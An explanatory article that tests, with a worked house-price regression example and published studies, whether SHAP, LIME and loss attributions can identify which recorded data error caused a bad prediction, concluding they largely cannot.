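# Can SHAP and Other Feature Attributions Reveal Which Data Errors Cause a Model's Prediction Errors?

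## What do SHAP and LIME compute, and what would it mean to find the data error behind a bad prediction?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017. Both can work without access to the model's internals, by comparing its outputs on altered inputs.

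People use these lists to check what a model relies on and to look for faults. When a model's prediction for one row of data is badly wrong, an analyst may suspect the input with the largest number and check whether someone mistyped it. Whether that is a sensible way to search depends on what the numbers measure and on when a recorded value can fairly be blamed for a bad prediction.

### A small model of house prices

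A regression model predicts a quantity (the target) from several input variables (the features). For example, a model might predict a house's sale price from its floor area and number of rooms. The model's residual on one house is the predicted price minus the actual sale price. Statisticians usually square the residual so that predictions that are too high and too low both count as error, and large errors count disproportionately.

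The following model is small enough to check by hand, with prices in thousands and areas in square metres:

price = 100 + 2 × area + 10 × rooms

Suppose the average house has an area of 100 and 4 rooms, and the two features are independent, so knowing a house's area doesn't help predict its number of rooms. Real houses aren't like this, and the difference matters a good deal, but assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic. The average prediction is then 100 + 200 + 40 = 340.

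A house of 150 square metres with 5 rooms sold for 450. The model predicts 100 + 300 + 50 = 450, so the residual is zero. All three recorded values are correct.

### What counts as a data error, and where it can sit

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between a database entry and the real-world fact it should represent. It lists 35 types of problem and separates true errors from "error indicators", which are patterns that suggest an error but take judgment to confirm. Outliers are only indicators. In the paper's sample database, most employees earn between 40,000 and 80,000, but one salary of 205,000 is correct because that employee is the head of security. The paper also describes a salary of 54,000 entered as 10,000, which is wrong even though 10,000 is a permissible value. Only comparing a value with the facts can show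 whether it is an error.

Where an error occurs matters as much as whether there is one. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) deliberately corrupted datasets and measured how much worse fifteen algorithms performed, five of them for regression. They treated feature accuracy and target accuracy as separate dimensions, and tested bad values in the training data, the test data, or both. For a numerical feature, their accuracy score is one minus the ratio of the average absolute error to the mean of the true values, so calculating it requires knowing the true values. If recorded floor areas are off by 5 square metres on average and the true mean is 100, the score is 0.95.

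In the house example, a data error can produce a residual in three ways. If a clerk enters the area as 170 when someone asks for a valuation, the model predicts 490 and the residual is 40. If the clerk enters the features correctly but records the sale price as 540, the residual is −90, even though the prediction was correct. Errors in the training data instead affect the coefficients the model learns. If bad training rows lowered the coefficient on area from 2 to 1.8, the model would value the house at 420, which is 30 too low, even though the house's own record contained no errors.

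Many errors come from the processing pipeline, the code that prepares data for the model, rather than from clerks or instruments. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann describe a case from practice in *JENGA*, their paper on a software library for testing models against corrupted data. Some records lacked a person's age, and an engineer unfamiliar with the model wrote code that replaced every missing age with zero. The model then treated those people as toddlers. In another case, separate code in separate cloud environments processed the training data and the live data, and the two versions came to differ, which caused errors that were hard to detect. The library also simulates developers writing values to the wrong column or recording durations in milliseconds when the model expects seconds.

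Labels can get swapped too. In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues mimicked a typical bug of this sort by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through a simulated hospital deployment. Instruments also drift out of calibration. In the catalogue by Bhadauria and colleagues, small timing faults in the devices that log working hours change some salaries by several tens of dollars between payroll runs, without anyone noticing.

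Here is what some of these faults would do to the example house, whose true values are 150 square metres and 5 rooms:

| Kind of error | Recorded area | Recorded rooms | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit (square feet) | 1,615 | 5 | 3,380 | 2,930 |
| Swapped columns | 5 | 150 | 1,610 | 1,160 |
| Missing room count filled with zero | 150 | 0 | 400 | −50 |
| Measuring device reads 4% too long | 156 | 5 | 462 | 12 |

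A simple range check would catch the wrong unit and the swapped columns. The drifting device is harder to catch because a house size of 156 square metres and a residual of 12 are both unremarkable.

Not every drift is a data error, however. In the hospital data, Lundberg and colleagues found that the feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, gradually became less useful for predicting how long procedures would take, because a change in technology and staffing had altered the procedures themselves. The records were accurate, but the training data no longer reflected how the procedures were done, so correcting entries would not have helped. This kind of problem requires a new model.

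### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP is based on a rule from cooperative game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s to divide a joint payoff among players who had contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

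The calculation starts as if nothing were known about the row. The best available figure is then the average prediction, 340 in the example. Reveal the features one at a time and the figure moves, until all of them are known and it equals the model's actual prediction. A feature's SHAP value is the amount by which the figure moves when that feature comes in, averaged over all the orders in which the features could come in. For feature i among M features, the formula is:

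φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The factorial fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so v(S) needs stand-ins for the unknown values. They come from background data, a set of reference rows, often a sample of the training data. The software keeps the row's own values for the features in S, fills in the others from each background row in turn, and averages the resulting predictions. (That is marginal SHAP; conditional SHAP picks stand-ins that fit the known values, and the two agree only when the features are independent.)

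With two features there are just four sets to consider. For the house of 150 square metres and 5 rooms:

- nothing known: 340
- only the area known: 100 + 300 + 40 = 440
- only the rooms known: 100 + 200 + 50 = 350
- both known: 450

Each fraction in the formula is one half. The SHAP value of area is ½ × (440 − 340) + ½ × (450 − 350) = 100, and that of rooms is ½ × (350 − 340) + ½ × (450 − 440) = 10. They add up to 110, the difference between this prediction of 450 and the average prediction of 340. For every model and every row, the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. This is the sum rule, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that, once we fix what it means for a feature to be unknown, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy this rule, give no credit to a feature absent from the input, and never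 lower a feature's credit when the model changes to depend on it more.

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value can be computed directly as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. That gives 2 × (150 − 100) = 100 for area and 10 × (5 − 4) = 10 for rooms, as before. Lundberg and Lee's paper adds these values to the model's constant term, which must be a slip. The constant here is 100, so the total would be 210, but the prediction is 450. The values have to be added to the average prediction instead.

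The order in which features are revealed makes no difference in the house model, because each feature adds the same amount whenever it comes in. Averaging over orders matters when features interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the smallest possible case, a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, with reference values of 0. The input revealed first leaves the output at 0, because the other input is still 0, and the one revealed second raises it to 1. Averaging over both orders gives each input a half. If the reference values are 1 and 0 instead, the first input gets nothing and the second gets everything, although the model and the prediction are the same.

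The choice of background data also affects the SHAP values for the house. Suppose an agent who deals in large properties uses background data with a mean area of 160 and a mean of 5 rooms. The average prediction rises to 470, the SHAP value of area falls from 100 to −20, and that of rooms becomes 0. Both sets of values are correct because SHAP values are always relative to the background data. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them along with the attributions.

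SHAP values are also hard to compute exactly, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, and 20 features already make more than a million sets. General-purpose SHAP software therefore samples the sets, which introduces some sampling error. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the values exactly in a reasonable time, which helps explain why SHAP is so common in work with tabular data.

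### How LIME fits a line

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), instead relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single row. It generates many altered copies of the row and runs the model on each. Copies closer to the original count more, with each weighted by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a few features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero. It then fits a linear model to the results by weighted least squares, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation. In one of the paper's timings, with 5,000 altered copies and a random forest of 1,000 trees, this took under three seconds on a laptop.

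Because the house model is linear, a linear fit to the raw values recovers the model's coefficients, 2 for area and 10 for rooms, if we ignore any penalty for complexity. These are slopes, the amounts that one more square metre or one more room would add to the price, and they would be the same for a house of 60 square metres.

SHAP and LIME rank different features first, though both results are correct. SHAP gives area ten times the share of rooms because this house is much further from the average in area than in rooms. LIME gives rooms five times the coefficient of area because one more room adds more to the prediction than one more square metre. An analyst who suspects the feature with the largest number would therefore check the floor area when using SHAP and the room count when using LIME.

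The conflict comes partly from the choice of inputs. In the original LIME paper, the altered copies switch parts of the input on or off, such as words in a text, rather than giving them new numerical values. If "off" means the average value, LIME's coefficients for the house become 100 and 10, the same as the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee showed more generally that LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values when it uses one particular set of weights and no penalty for complexity. LIME's usual weights are a matter of judgment and do not give this general result.

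### Why people expect attributions to expose bad data

Researchers have hoped that explanations would help with debugging since LIME was introduced. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data looks excellent in testing but fails in use. The flaw is very hard to find by looking at raw data and predictions, but it would be obvious if an explanation listed the ID number among the reasons for a diagnosis. They also trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

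These successes are real, and people understandably generalised from them. Lundberg and colleagues also recommend attributions for debugging and for monitoring models in use. For monitoring, they explain the model's loss (the size of its error) instead of its prediction. In the ID and newsgroup cases, though, the fault was that the model relied on something it should not have used. The recorded values were correct, since the ID numbers were presumably the patients' own and the word "Posting" really was in the messages. An explanation of what a model relies on is well suited to finding this kind of fault. Expecting it also to find a wrong number in a feature the model is right to use requires a further assumption.

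Franics and Darr (2025) take that step in *Multivariate Temporal Regression at Scale*, which proposes a framework for improving the data behind regression models. Explanation by SHAP and LIME is one of the framework's three pillars. They suggest that SHAP values "might reveal that erratic sensor readings disproportionately influence prediction errors", so engineers would know which sensor to recalibrate. Their main test predicts soybean yields in several US regions from daily measurements over a 214-day season. Heatmaps show which measurements matter and when, a language-processing step turns them into a report, and experts use the report to remove irrelevant features and correct inconsistencies. With the heaviest pruning, the mean squared error on yields fell from 0.035 to 0.022.

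That gain is worthwhile, but it does not show that SHAP found faulty readings, because the experiment contained no readings that the researchers knew to be wrong and could use to check a diagnosis. Their synthetic dataset comes closer to such a check. It has 20 variables that determine the target and 10 unrelated to it, and pruning removed 8 of the 10. But an irrelevant variable's values may be accurate, so removing it is not the same as finding a data error. Pruning also reduced the prediction error only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.2245. That is a reduction of about 6%, although the paper's table gives it as 25%.

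### Three claims, and a measure for the one that matters

Treating an attribution as a diagnosis confuses three claims: that a feature moved the prediction, that its recorded value is wrong, and that the wrong value caused the residual. SHAP and LIME are designed to address the first claim, but an analyst trying to explain a bad prediction wants to know whether the third is true.

A value can strongly affect a prediction without being wrong. In the correctly recorded house, floor area moved the prediction by 100, more than any other feature did. A data error can also have no effect on the prediction. If the file gives the wrong roof colour but the model does not use roof colour, the prediction stays the same.

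A wrong value can move the prediction without causing any residual. Suppose two eager buyers push the price of the house up to 480, and a clerk wrongly enters its area as 165. The model predicts 100 + 330 + 50 = 480, so the residual is zero. Correcting the area lowers the prediction to 450, which is 30 too low.

In *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025) separate similar questions. They focus on people who falsify their own records, for instance by inflating their income on a loan application. They plan a diagnostic tool that would identify the erroneous features, estimate how likely each error is to be deliberate, and measure its influence on the model's output. These tasks are distinct because detecting an error requires comparing a value with the facts, or a proxy for them, while measuring its influence requires running the model.

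For the claim that a wrong value caused the residual, there is a direct test: put the true value in its place and see what happens to the miss. The error effect is the change in a row's squared residual that results. Counted so that a harmful error gets a positive number, it is:

error effect = (residual with the recorded value)² − (residual with the true value)²

When the clerk entered 170 for 150 and the house sold for 450, the residual was 40 with the recorded area and would have been 0 with the true one, so the error effect is 1,600. The wrong roof colour has an error effect of zero. For the house that sold for 480, the error effect of the wrong area is 0 − 900 = −900, so the mistake happened to improve the prediction.

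When one row contains several errors, their effects do not simply add up. Suppose the file gives the example house 170 square metres and 7 rooms. The prediction is 510, the residual is 60, and its square is 3,600. Correcting only the area leaves a residual of 20, so the error effect of the area is 3,600 − 400 = 3,200. Correcting only the rooms leaves a residual of 40, for an error effect of 2,000. The two effects total 5,200, more than the squared residual, because the part that the errors produce jointly is counted in both effects. The area still clearly ranks first in this case. Errors can also offset each other. An area 10 square metres too large and a room count 2 too low cancel exactly, so correcting either one alone makes the prediction worse.

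The same test works for errors elsewhere in the data. Correcting a wrong sale price changes the residual but not the prediction. For an error in the training data, the analyst has to correct the value, retrain the model, and compare the residuals on the row with the bad prediction, which may well not be the row that contained the error.

All of this requires knowing the true value, which analysts don't have in ordinary work. Researchers therefore start with data they trust and insert errors on purpose, so they know where each error is and how it changed the predictions.

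## Can an explanation of a prediction show which value made it wrong?

We can test this on one house in the house-price model. It has an area of 150 square metres and 4 rooms, and it sold for 440, which is exactly what the model predicts (100 + 300 + 40 = 440). A clerk could record this house wrongly in two ways. Row (a) lists 7 rooms instead of 4, and row (b) lists an area of 100 instead of 150. Everything else in each row, including the price, is correct, so the one wrong value causes the whole residual.

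| | Row (a): rooms 7 instead of 4 | Row (b): area 100 instead of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 470 | 340 |
| Residual | 30 | −100 |
| SHAP value of area | 100 | 0 |
| SHAP value of rooms | 30 | 0 |
| LIME coefficient of area | 2 | 2 |
| LIME coefficient of rooms | 10 | 10 |
| Error effect of the wrong value | 900 | 10,000 |

In row (a), SHAP gives area a much larger value than rooms, although the area is correct and the number of rooms is wrong. An analyst who rechecked the feature with the largest SHAP value would find no error. LIME ranks rooms first in row (a), but it does so for every house, including the one in row (b), where the error is in the area.

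Row (b) has the larger residual, but SHAP doesn't indicate which value is wrong, because the recorded house is exactly average. This can happen in practice, since many analysts replace a missing value with the feature's average. In a linear model with independent features, that always sets the feature's SHAP value to zero, however far the average is from the true value.

In this model a SHAP value is the coefficient times the recorded value's distance from the mean, and a mistake splits that distance in two:

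SHAP value = coefficient × (true value − mean) + coefficient × (recorded value − true value)

The first term is the SHAP value that a correct record would have received, and the second is the amount the mistake added to both the SHAP value and the residual. In row (a) the split is 100 + 0 for area and 0 + 30 for rooms. In row (b) it is 100 − 100 for area. The analyst sees only the totals. The SHAP value of rooms in row (a) equals the residual of 30 only because the true number of rooms, 4, is average. If the true number had been 5, the SHAP value would still be 30, but the mistake would have added only 20.

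The zeros in row (b) also don't show that neither feature matters to the prediction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, SHAP can be no better than random guessing as a guide to how the prediction would respond if a feature changed. They warn against reading values near zero as no effect, and quote a clinical-trial analysis that did so when it concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Linear models are an exception, since dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the slope. But this doesn't work in row (b), where the SHAP value and the distance from the mean are both zero.

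They advise skipping the attribution and querying the model repeatedly with changed inputs. That works well here, since replacing 100 with 150 in row (b) moves the prediction from 340 to 440, but it is hard to know to try 150.

### Explaining the residual instead

Sarpong and Commey write a feature attribution as φ(f, x), a function of the model f and the row's features x. This does not include the observed target, y, so perhaps it is unfair to expect an explanation of a prediction to account for its error. An obvious fix is to apply the same methods to the residual, f(x) − y, which does include y.

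This turns out to make no difference. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, proved that SHAP, LIME and a third method, integrated gradients, return the same numbers for the residual as for the prediction. They call such methods deviation-agnostic. A second paper, Idé and Abe's *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), gives the formal definition. An attribution A is deviation-agnostic if, for every model, row and feature, adding any amount Δ to the observed target leaves it unchanged:

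A(x, y) = A(x, y + Δ)

The proof for SHAP takes two steps. The SHAP formula averages differences between expected predictions, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). For the residual, y is the same fixed number whichever features are known, so each v(S) becomes v(S) − y. Every difference is then

[v(S ∪ {i}) − y] − [v(S) − y] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

and y has gone. In row (a), the expected predictions are 340 with nothing known, 440 with the area, 370 with the rooms and 470 with both. Subtracting the price of 440 turns them into −100, 0, −70 and 30. The SHAP value of area is ½ × (0 + 100) + ½ × (30 + 70) = 100, and that of rooms is ½ × (−70 + 100) + ½ × (30 − 0) = 30, the same as before.

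The proof assumes that the analyst chooses the background data without regard to y. If the analyst compared the house only with others that sold for about 440, the attributions would depend on the target, but because of that choice rather than anything SHAP does.

Integrated gradients is a method that people mostly apply to neural networks. It starts from a baseline input x⁰, moves in a straight line to the row being explained, and averages the model's slope along the way. A feature's score is that average slope times the distance the feature has moved:

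IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the row. Replacing f with f − y does not change the attribution, because y does not vary with xᵢ and so adds nothing to the slope.

Fitting LIME to residuals instead of predictions changes only the intercept, the constant term of the fitted line. The altered copies differ only in their features, so the same target, 440, is subtracted from the output for each one. In the house model, the intercept falls from 100 to −340 and the slopes stay at 2 and 10. LIME's penalty for complexity does not change this, because it applies only to the slopes. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) says that using LIME amounts to assuming that "the model is always right".

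All three methods share this property because they are mathematically related. Idé and Abe also showed that SHAP values agree with integrated gradients averaged over the background data, up to the second-order terms of a power series, and that LIME without its penalty estimates the slope from which integrated gradients are built. All three describe the shape of the model around a row or along a path to it. The proofs hold for nonlinear models too, but only when the quantity being explained is the plain difference between the prediction and the target. Squaring that difference first breaks the cancellation.

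### The same input with different targets

To illustrate the theorem, Idé and Abe used a model with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂). Their other paper gives the second factor as sin(πx₂), apparently a misprint, because the model would then be zero everywhere along the line x₂ = 0, where the test takes place. At the input (½, 0) the model predicts 0. They paired this one input with targets of +1, −1 and 0, so that the prediction is too low, too high and exactly right. For this model it is possible to work out the scores exactly:

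| Method | Target +1 | Target −1 | Target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LIME | −2π, 0 | −2π, 0 | −2π, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | −2/3, 8/3 | −2/3, 8/3 | −2/3, 8/3 |
| Likelihood compensation | −1/6, 0 | 1/6, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each cell gives the score of x₁ and then that of x₂. Only likelihood compensation, the researchers' own method, distinguishes the three cases. It looks for a change to the inputs that would bring the prediction into line with the target. LIME gives x₁ a large score even when the prediction is perfect. Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline, and changing it can change which input ranks first.

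The theorem determines the first four rows, so the test illustrates the result but adds little evidence for it. The test also doesn't show that x₁ was wrong. The example is made up and contains no recording errors, and a wrong target would produce the same three cases.

The theorem concerns a single row whose target changes, so across many rows, badly predicted ones could still tend to have distinctive attributions. Real data can help show whether they do. Idé and Abe studied a commercial model that predicted electricity use in an office building in India from 12 weather and calendar inputs. Over one month of hourly data, the model's predictions were badly wrong on 2 October and again from 18 to 20 October. LIME's scores followed the same weekly pattern throughout the month, with nothing to distinguish either period.

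The older methods did better on three public datasets. Idé and Abe took the five worst outliers in each and compared the other methods' scores with those of likelihood compensation. LIME's top quarter of features overlapped with likelihood compensation's by 80% to 100% on average, and SHAP's by 67% to 80%. This agreement is high for methods that ignore the target, probably because all these scores tend to be large where the model's slope is steep. The signs of the scores matched less well, in 48% to 85% of features for LIME and 65% to 86% for SHAP.

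A case from the diabetes dataset shows why the signs differ. For one patient, the model predicted much more disease progression than doctors observed. SHAP gave body-mass index a positive score because the prediction was above average, and would have done so whatever the patient's outcome. Likelihood compensation gave the index a negative score, meaning that it was too high for such mild progression. The datasets contained no values known to be wrong, so these comparisons cannot show which method was right.

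### LIME on large and ordinary errors in retail

The most direct study of attributions for good and bad predictions is *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020). The researchers worked with analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch supermarket company, who wanted to know why a complex sales model sometimes missed by a wide margin. The data covered 563 stores at four-week intervals from 2010 to 2015, with 45 features describing finances, staff and premises. The researchers trained a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, on 21,415 observations from the first four years and tested it on 12,239 from the last two. The model predicted well, explaining 96% of the variation in sales.

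They called an error large if it exceeded the third quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles, a standard rule for outliers. About 4% of predictions had large errors. They then used LIME to identify the five most important features for each prediction in the test set. They reasoned that if LIME could help explain large errors, these features should differ between the predictions with large errors and the rest.

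| Feature | Large errors | Acceptable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising costs | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Total contract hours | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Number of transactions | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Floor surface | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Total headcount | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Month | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Mean staff tenure | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Earnings index | 3.3% | 3.1% |

The two columns are nearly identical. Lucic and colleagues describe the figures as the share of cases in which a feature made LIME's top five, but those shares would add up to 500%, since every case has five top features, and each column adds up to only about 95%. The figures seem to be shares of all the top-five places instead. If so, advertising costs were in the top five for about 94% of cases in both groups, which makes them even less useful for telling the groups apart. Month would be in the top five for about 55% of the large errors and 47%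 of the others. That difference may be real, but it is too small to help much with a particular store.

The analysts' reactions point the same way. Lucic and colleagues had meant to show LIME explanations to a control group in a user study and ask questions about the errors. They dropped the plan because employees who tried it out could not make sense of the questions. (The method they tested instead, their own, reports which ranges of feature values would have led to a reasonable prediction.)

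The table covers only one retailer and only LIME. Nobody knew what had caused the large errors, so some may have had nothing to do with wrong data. The table also counts how often each feature appears in the top five but leaves out how large its score was. If someone had entered a store's advertising costs with three extra zeros, advertising costs would have been in the top five with or without the mistake, so the count would have been the same.

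### Several corrections fit the same row

A method that takes account of the observed price escapes the theorem. It does not escape a more basic problem, which is that the row itself may not contain the answer. The record in row (b) gives an area of 100, 4 rooms and a price of 440. At least three different houses could lie behind it:

- a house of 150 square metres with 4 rooms that sold for 440, whose area the clerk got wrong
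- a house of 100 square metres with 14 rooms that sold for 440, whose room count the clerk got wrong
- a house of 100 square metres with 4 rooms that sold for 340, whose price the clerk got wrong

The model predicts the true price of all three houses perfectly, and all three have the same record. Any method that uses only the model and this record must therefore give the same answer for each house. If that answer is a single value, it is wrong for at least two of the houses. Statisticians say that the cause is not identifiable from the data.

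In terms of corrections, raising the area by 50, raising the rooms by 10 or lowering the price by 100 would each remove the residual. So would many combinations, since the only requirement is

2 × (change in area) + 10 × (change in rooms) − (change in price) = 100

This is one equation with three unknowns. Raising the area by 25 and the rooms by 5 also satisfies it. The recorded values may also all be correct. The buyer may have overpaid, or the model's coefficient on area may be too low. With a coefficient of 3 instead of 2, the model would predict 100 + 300 + 40 = 440 for the house as recorded. The Indian office building was a similar case. Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, which the model's inputs did not cover, and Idé and Abe concluded that the building's equipment was most likely not at fault.

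Idé and colleagues describe the task as an inverse problem. A model turns features into a prediction, but when there are several features, there is no obvious way to work back from a bad prediction to the feature responsible. Likelihood compensation addresses this by favoring small changes to the inputs, and it allows for some noise in the target. Idé and Abe concede that the problem is "ill-posed" for any attribution method when the target is wrong by more than a reasonable amount. The third house in row (b) has such a target.

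National statistical offices faced the same difficulty with survey forms long before SHAP. If the parts of a household's budget do not add up to its total, at least one figure is wrong, but the mismatch does not show which. The usual solution, which Ivan Fellegi and Tim Holt proposed in 1976, is to change as few fields as possible. Statistics Canada's manual page *Error Localization* describes a tool the agency uses to apply this principle to records that fail consistency checks.

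For row (b), the principle rules out corrections that change more than one value, but leaves three single-value corrections tied. Choosing among them requires knowledge from outside the row. Ten more rooms would leave about 7 square metres per room, which is hard to believe. If the price comes from a land registry and the clerk copied the area from a handwritten form, the area is more likely to be wrong than the price. Some versions of the Fellegi–Holt method account for such differences by weighting each field by its reliability.

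Massoli (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, describes a similar case from Italy's statistics institute. A household reports a housing allowance larger than the 1,000 euros it spent on housing. An editor can lower the allowance, or change the record to say the household received none and blank out the amount. Either change makes the record consistent, and "choosing between them requires an intervention criterion". Massoli adds that the new values can be consistent without being accurate, so accuracy must be checked separately. The criterion can also mislead. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016) reports systematic differences in practice between data edited automatically with the Fellegi-Holt method and data edited by hand.

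More rows can help if the possible causes produce different patterns in the residuals. A measuring device that reads 4% too long produces residuals that grow with the size of the house, whereas wrongly omitting a fixed fee from every price produces the same residual each time. But in the house model, no number of rows can distinguish a clerk understating every area by 50 square metres from every recorded price being 100 too high, because both errors shift all the residuals by −100.

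### What a large attribution can still flag

Prediction attributions remain useful for finding one kind of error, an extreme value that has moved the prediction a long way. When a clerk enters the area of a 150-square-metre house in square feet, as 1,615, the SHAP value of area is 2 × (1,615 − 100) = 3,030. The correct area would have given 100, so the mistake added 2,930. This would be obvious to anyone comparing the SHAP values of area across all the houses. But when the device reads 156 instead of 150, the SHAP value rises only from 100 to 112, which would go unnoticed.

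Unlike a simple range check, an attribution takes the model's slope into account, so it ranks extreme values that affected the prediction above those that did not. In data on Californian housing, Idé and Abe looked at the district with the most anomalous prediction. Its average household was much larger than normal, and a simple outlier score flagged this. SHAP and LIME both gave household size a score close to zero, because it has almost no bearing on house values. Correcting that value is therefore a low priority if the aim is to repair predictions.

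The flag is least reliable for values near the average, as row (b) suggests. In Boston housing data, Idé and Abe examined a district with a bad prediction and a typical number of rooms per home. They computed its SHAP values ten times, each with a different sample of 100 background rows. The standard deviation of the score for rooms was larger than the score itself.

A flagged value may also be correct. A house that really has 1,615 square metres and sells for exactly what the model predicts gets the same SHAP value of 3,030 for its area.

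## Does it help to explain the error instead of the prediction?

SHAP can divide up any number that depends on a row's features, including the row's squared residual. The result is a loss attribution, which gives each feature a share of the squared error instead of the prediction. A feature's share is positive if knowing its value increased the error, averaged over the orders in which the features can be added, and negative if it reduced the error.

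Explaining the plain residual changes nothing, as Idé and Abe proved, because the observed target drops out of every difference in the SHAP formula. Squaring keeps it in. With f for the prediction and y for the target,

(f − y)² = f² − 2yf + y²

The last term is the same whichever features are known, so it cancels as before. The middle term stays because it multiplies the prediction by y. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about accuracy measures in general, that a feature's contribution to accuracy depends on the true target as well as on the prediction.

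### One wrong row, step by step

Row (a) is a good test. The 150-square-metre house has 4 rooms and sold for 440, but the clerk entered 7 rooms, so the model predicts 470.

The calculation works as it does for predictions, except that v(S) is now the expected squared error when only the features in S are known. The software fills in the unknown features from each background row, runs the model, subtracts the price, squares the difference and then averages the squares. Variation among the filled-in values therefore also counts as error. If the standard deviation is 30 square metres for area and 1.5 for room count, their contributions to the price have standard deviations of 60 and 15, and variances of 3,600 and 225.

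- nothing known: the average prediction of 340 is 100 too low, so the expected squared error is 10,000 + 3,600 + 225 = 13,825
- only the area known: the average prediction of 440 is exactly right, which leaves 225
- only the rooms known: the average prediction of 370 is 70 too low, which gives 4,900 + 3,600 = 8,500
- both known: the residual is 30, and its square is 900

The loss attribution of area is ½ × (225 − 13,825) + ½ × (900 − 8,500) = −10,600. The loss attribution of rooms is ½ × (8,500 − 13,825) + ½ × (900 − 225) = −2,325. Both are negative, so the wrong room count appears to have reduced the error.

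This happens because of the order in which the features are added. If the room count is added first, the prediction starts at the average of 340 for a house that sold for 440, and the three extra rooms move it closer to the sale price. If the room count is added second, the area has already raised the prediction to 440, and the extra rooms push it too high. The benefit in the first order is 5,325 and the harm in the second is only 675, so the average is a benefit.

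Comparing the row with a correct record of the same house shows where the mistake went:

| | Area | Rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded with 7 rooms | −10,600 | −2,325 | −12,925 |
| Recorded correctly, with 4 rooms | −13,600 | −225 | −13,825 |
| Difference | +3,000 | −2,100 | +900 |

The total rises by 900, which is the error effect of the wrong room count. But the attribution of area rises by 3,000, even though the area is correct, and the attribution of rooms falls by 2,100.

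### A formula for the loss attribution

For an additive model with independent features, a few lines of algebra give the loss attribution of any row. An additive model is one in which each feature contributes its own amount to the prediction, as in the house model. Four quantities are needed:

- uᵢ, the SHAP value of feature i for the prediction
- d, the average prediction minus the target
- r, the residual
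- sᵢ², the variance of feature i's contribution across the background data

When the features in S are known, the expected squared error is

v(S) = (d + sum of uⱼ over S)² + (sum of sⱼ² over the features not in S)

Bringing in feature i changes this by

2uᵢ × (d + sum of uⱼ over S) + uᵢ² − sᵢ²

Each of the other features comes before i in half of all orders, so on average the sum over S is half the total of the other features' SHAP values. Substituting that gives uᵢ × (2d + sum of all uⱼ) − sᵢ². By the sum rule, the residual r equals d plus the sum of all uⱼ, so the loss attribution is

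φᵢ = uᵢ(d + r) − sᵢ²

In row (a), d is −100 and r is 30, so d + r is −70. The formula gives 100 × (−70) − 3,600 = −10,600 for area and 30 × (−70) − 225 = −2,325 for rooms, as before.

The target enters only through d + r, which is the same for every feature in the row, and the variances sᵢ² don't depend on the row. A loss attribution therefore uses the observed price only as part of a single multiplier for the whole row, which cannot distinguish one feature from another. Any row-specific differences between features come from the SHAP values of the prediction, which don't depend on what the house sold for.

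In row (b), the clerk entered an area of 100 instead of 150. Both SHAP values are zero, so the loss attributions are −3,600 for area and −225 for rooms, whatever the price. These attributions make area look more helpful than rooms, even though area is the wrong value.

A similar limit applies to models that are not additive. *qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents software that splits squared error among the features of boosted-tree models. When the square is expanded, each feature's loss attribution for a row is a Shapley value for the squared prediction, which doesn't involve the target, minus twice the target times the feature's ordinary SHAP value. If a house's recorded price rises by 10, each feature's loss attribution therefore changes by −20 times its SHAP value, however complicated the model is.

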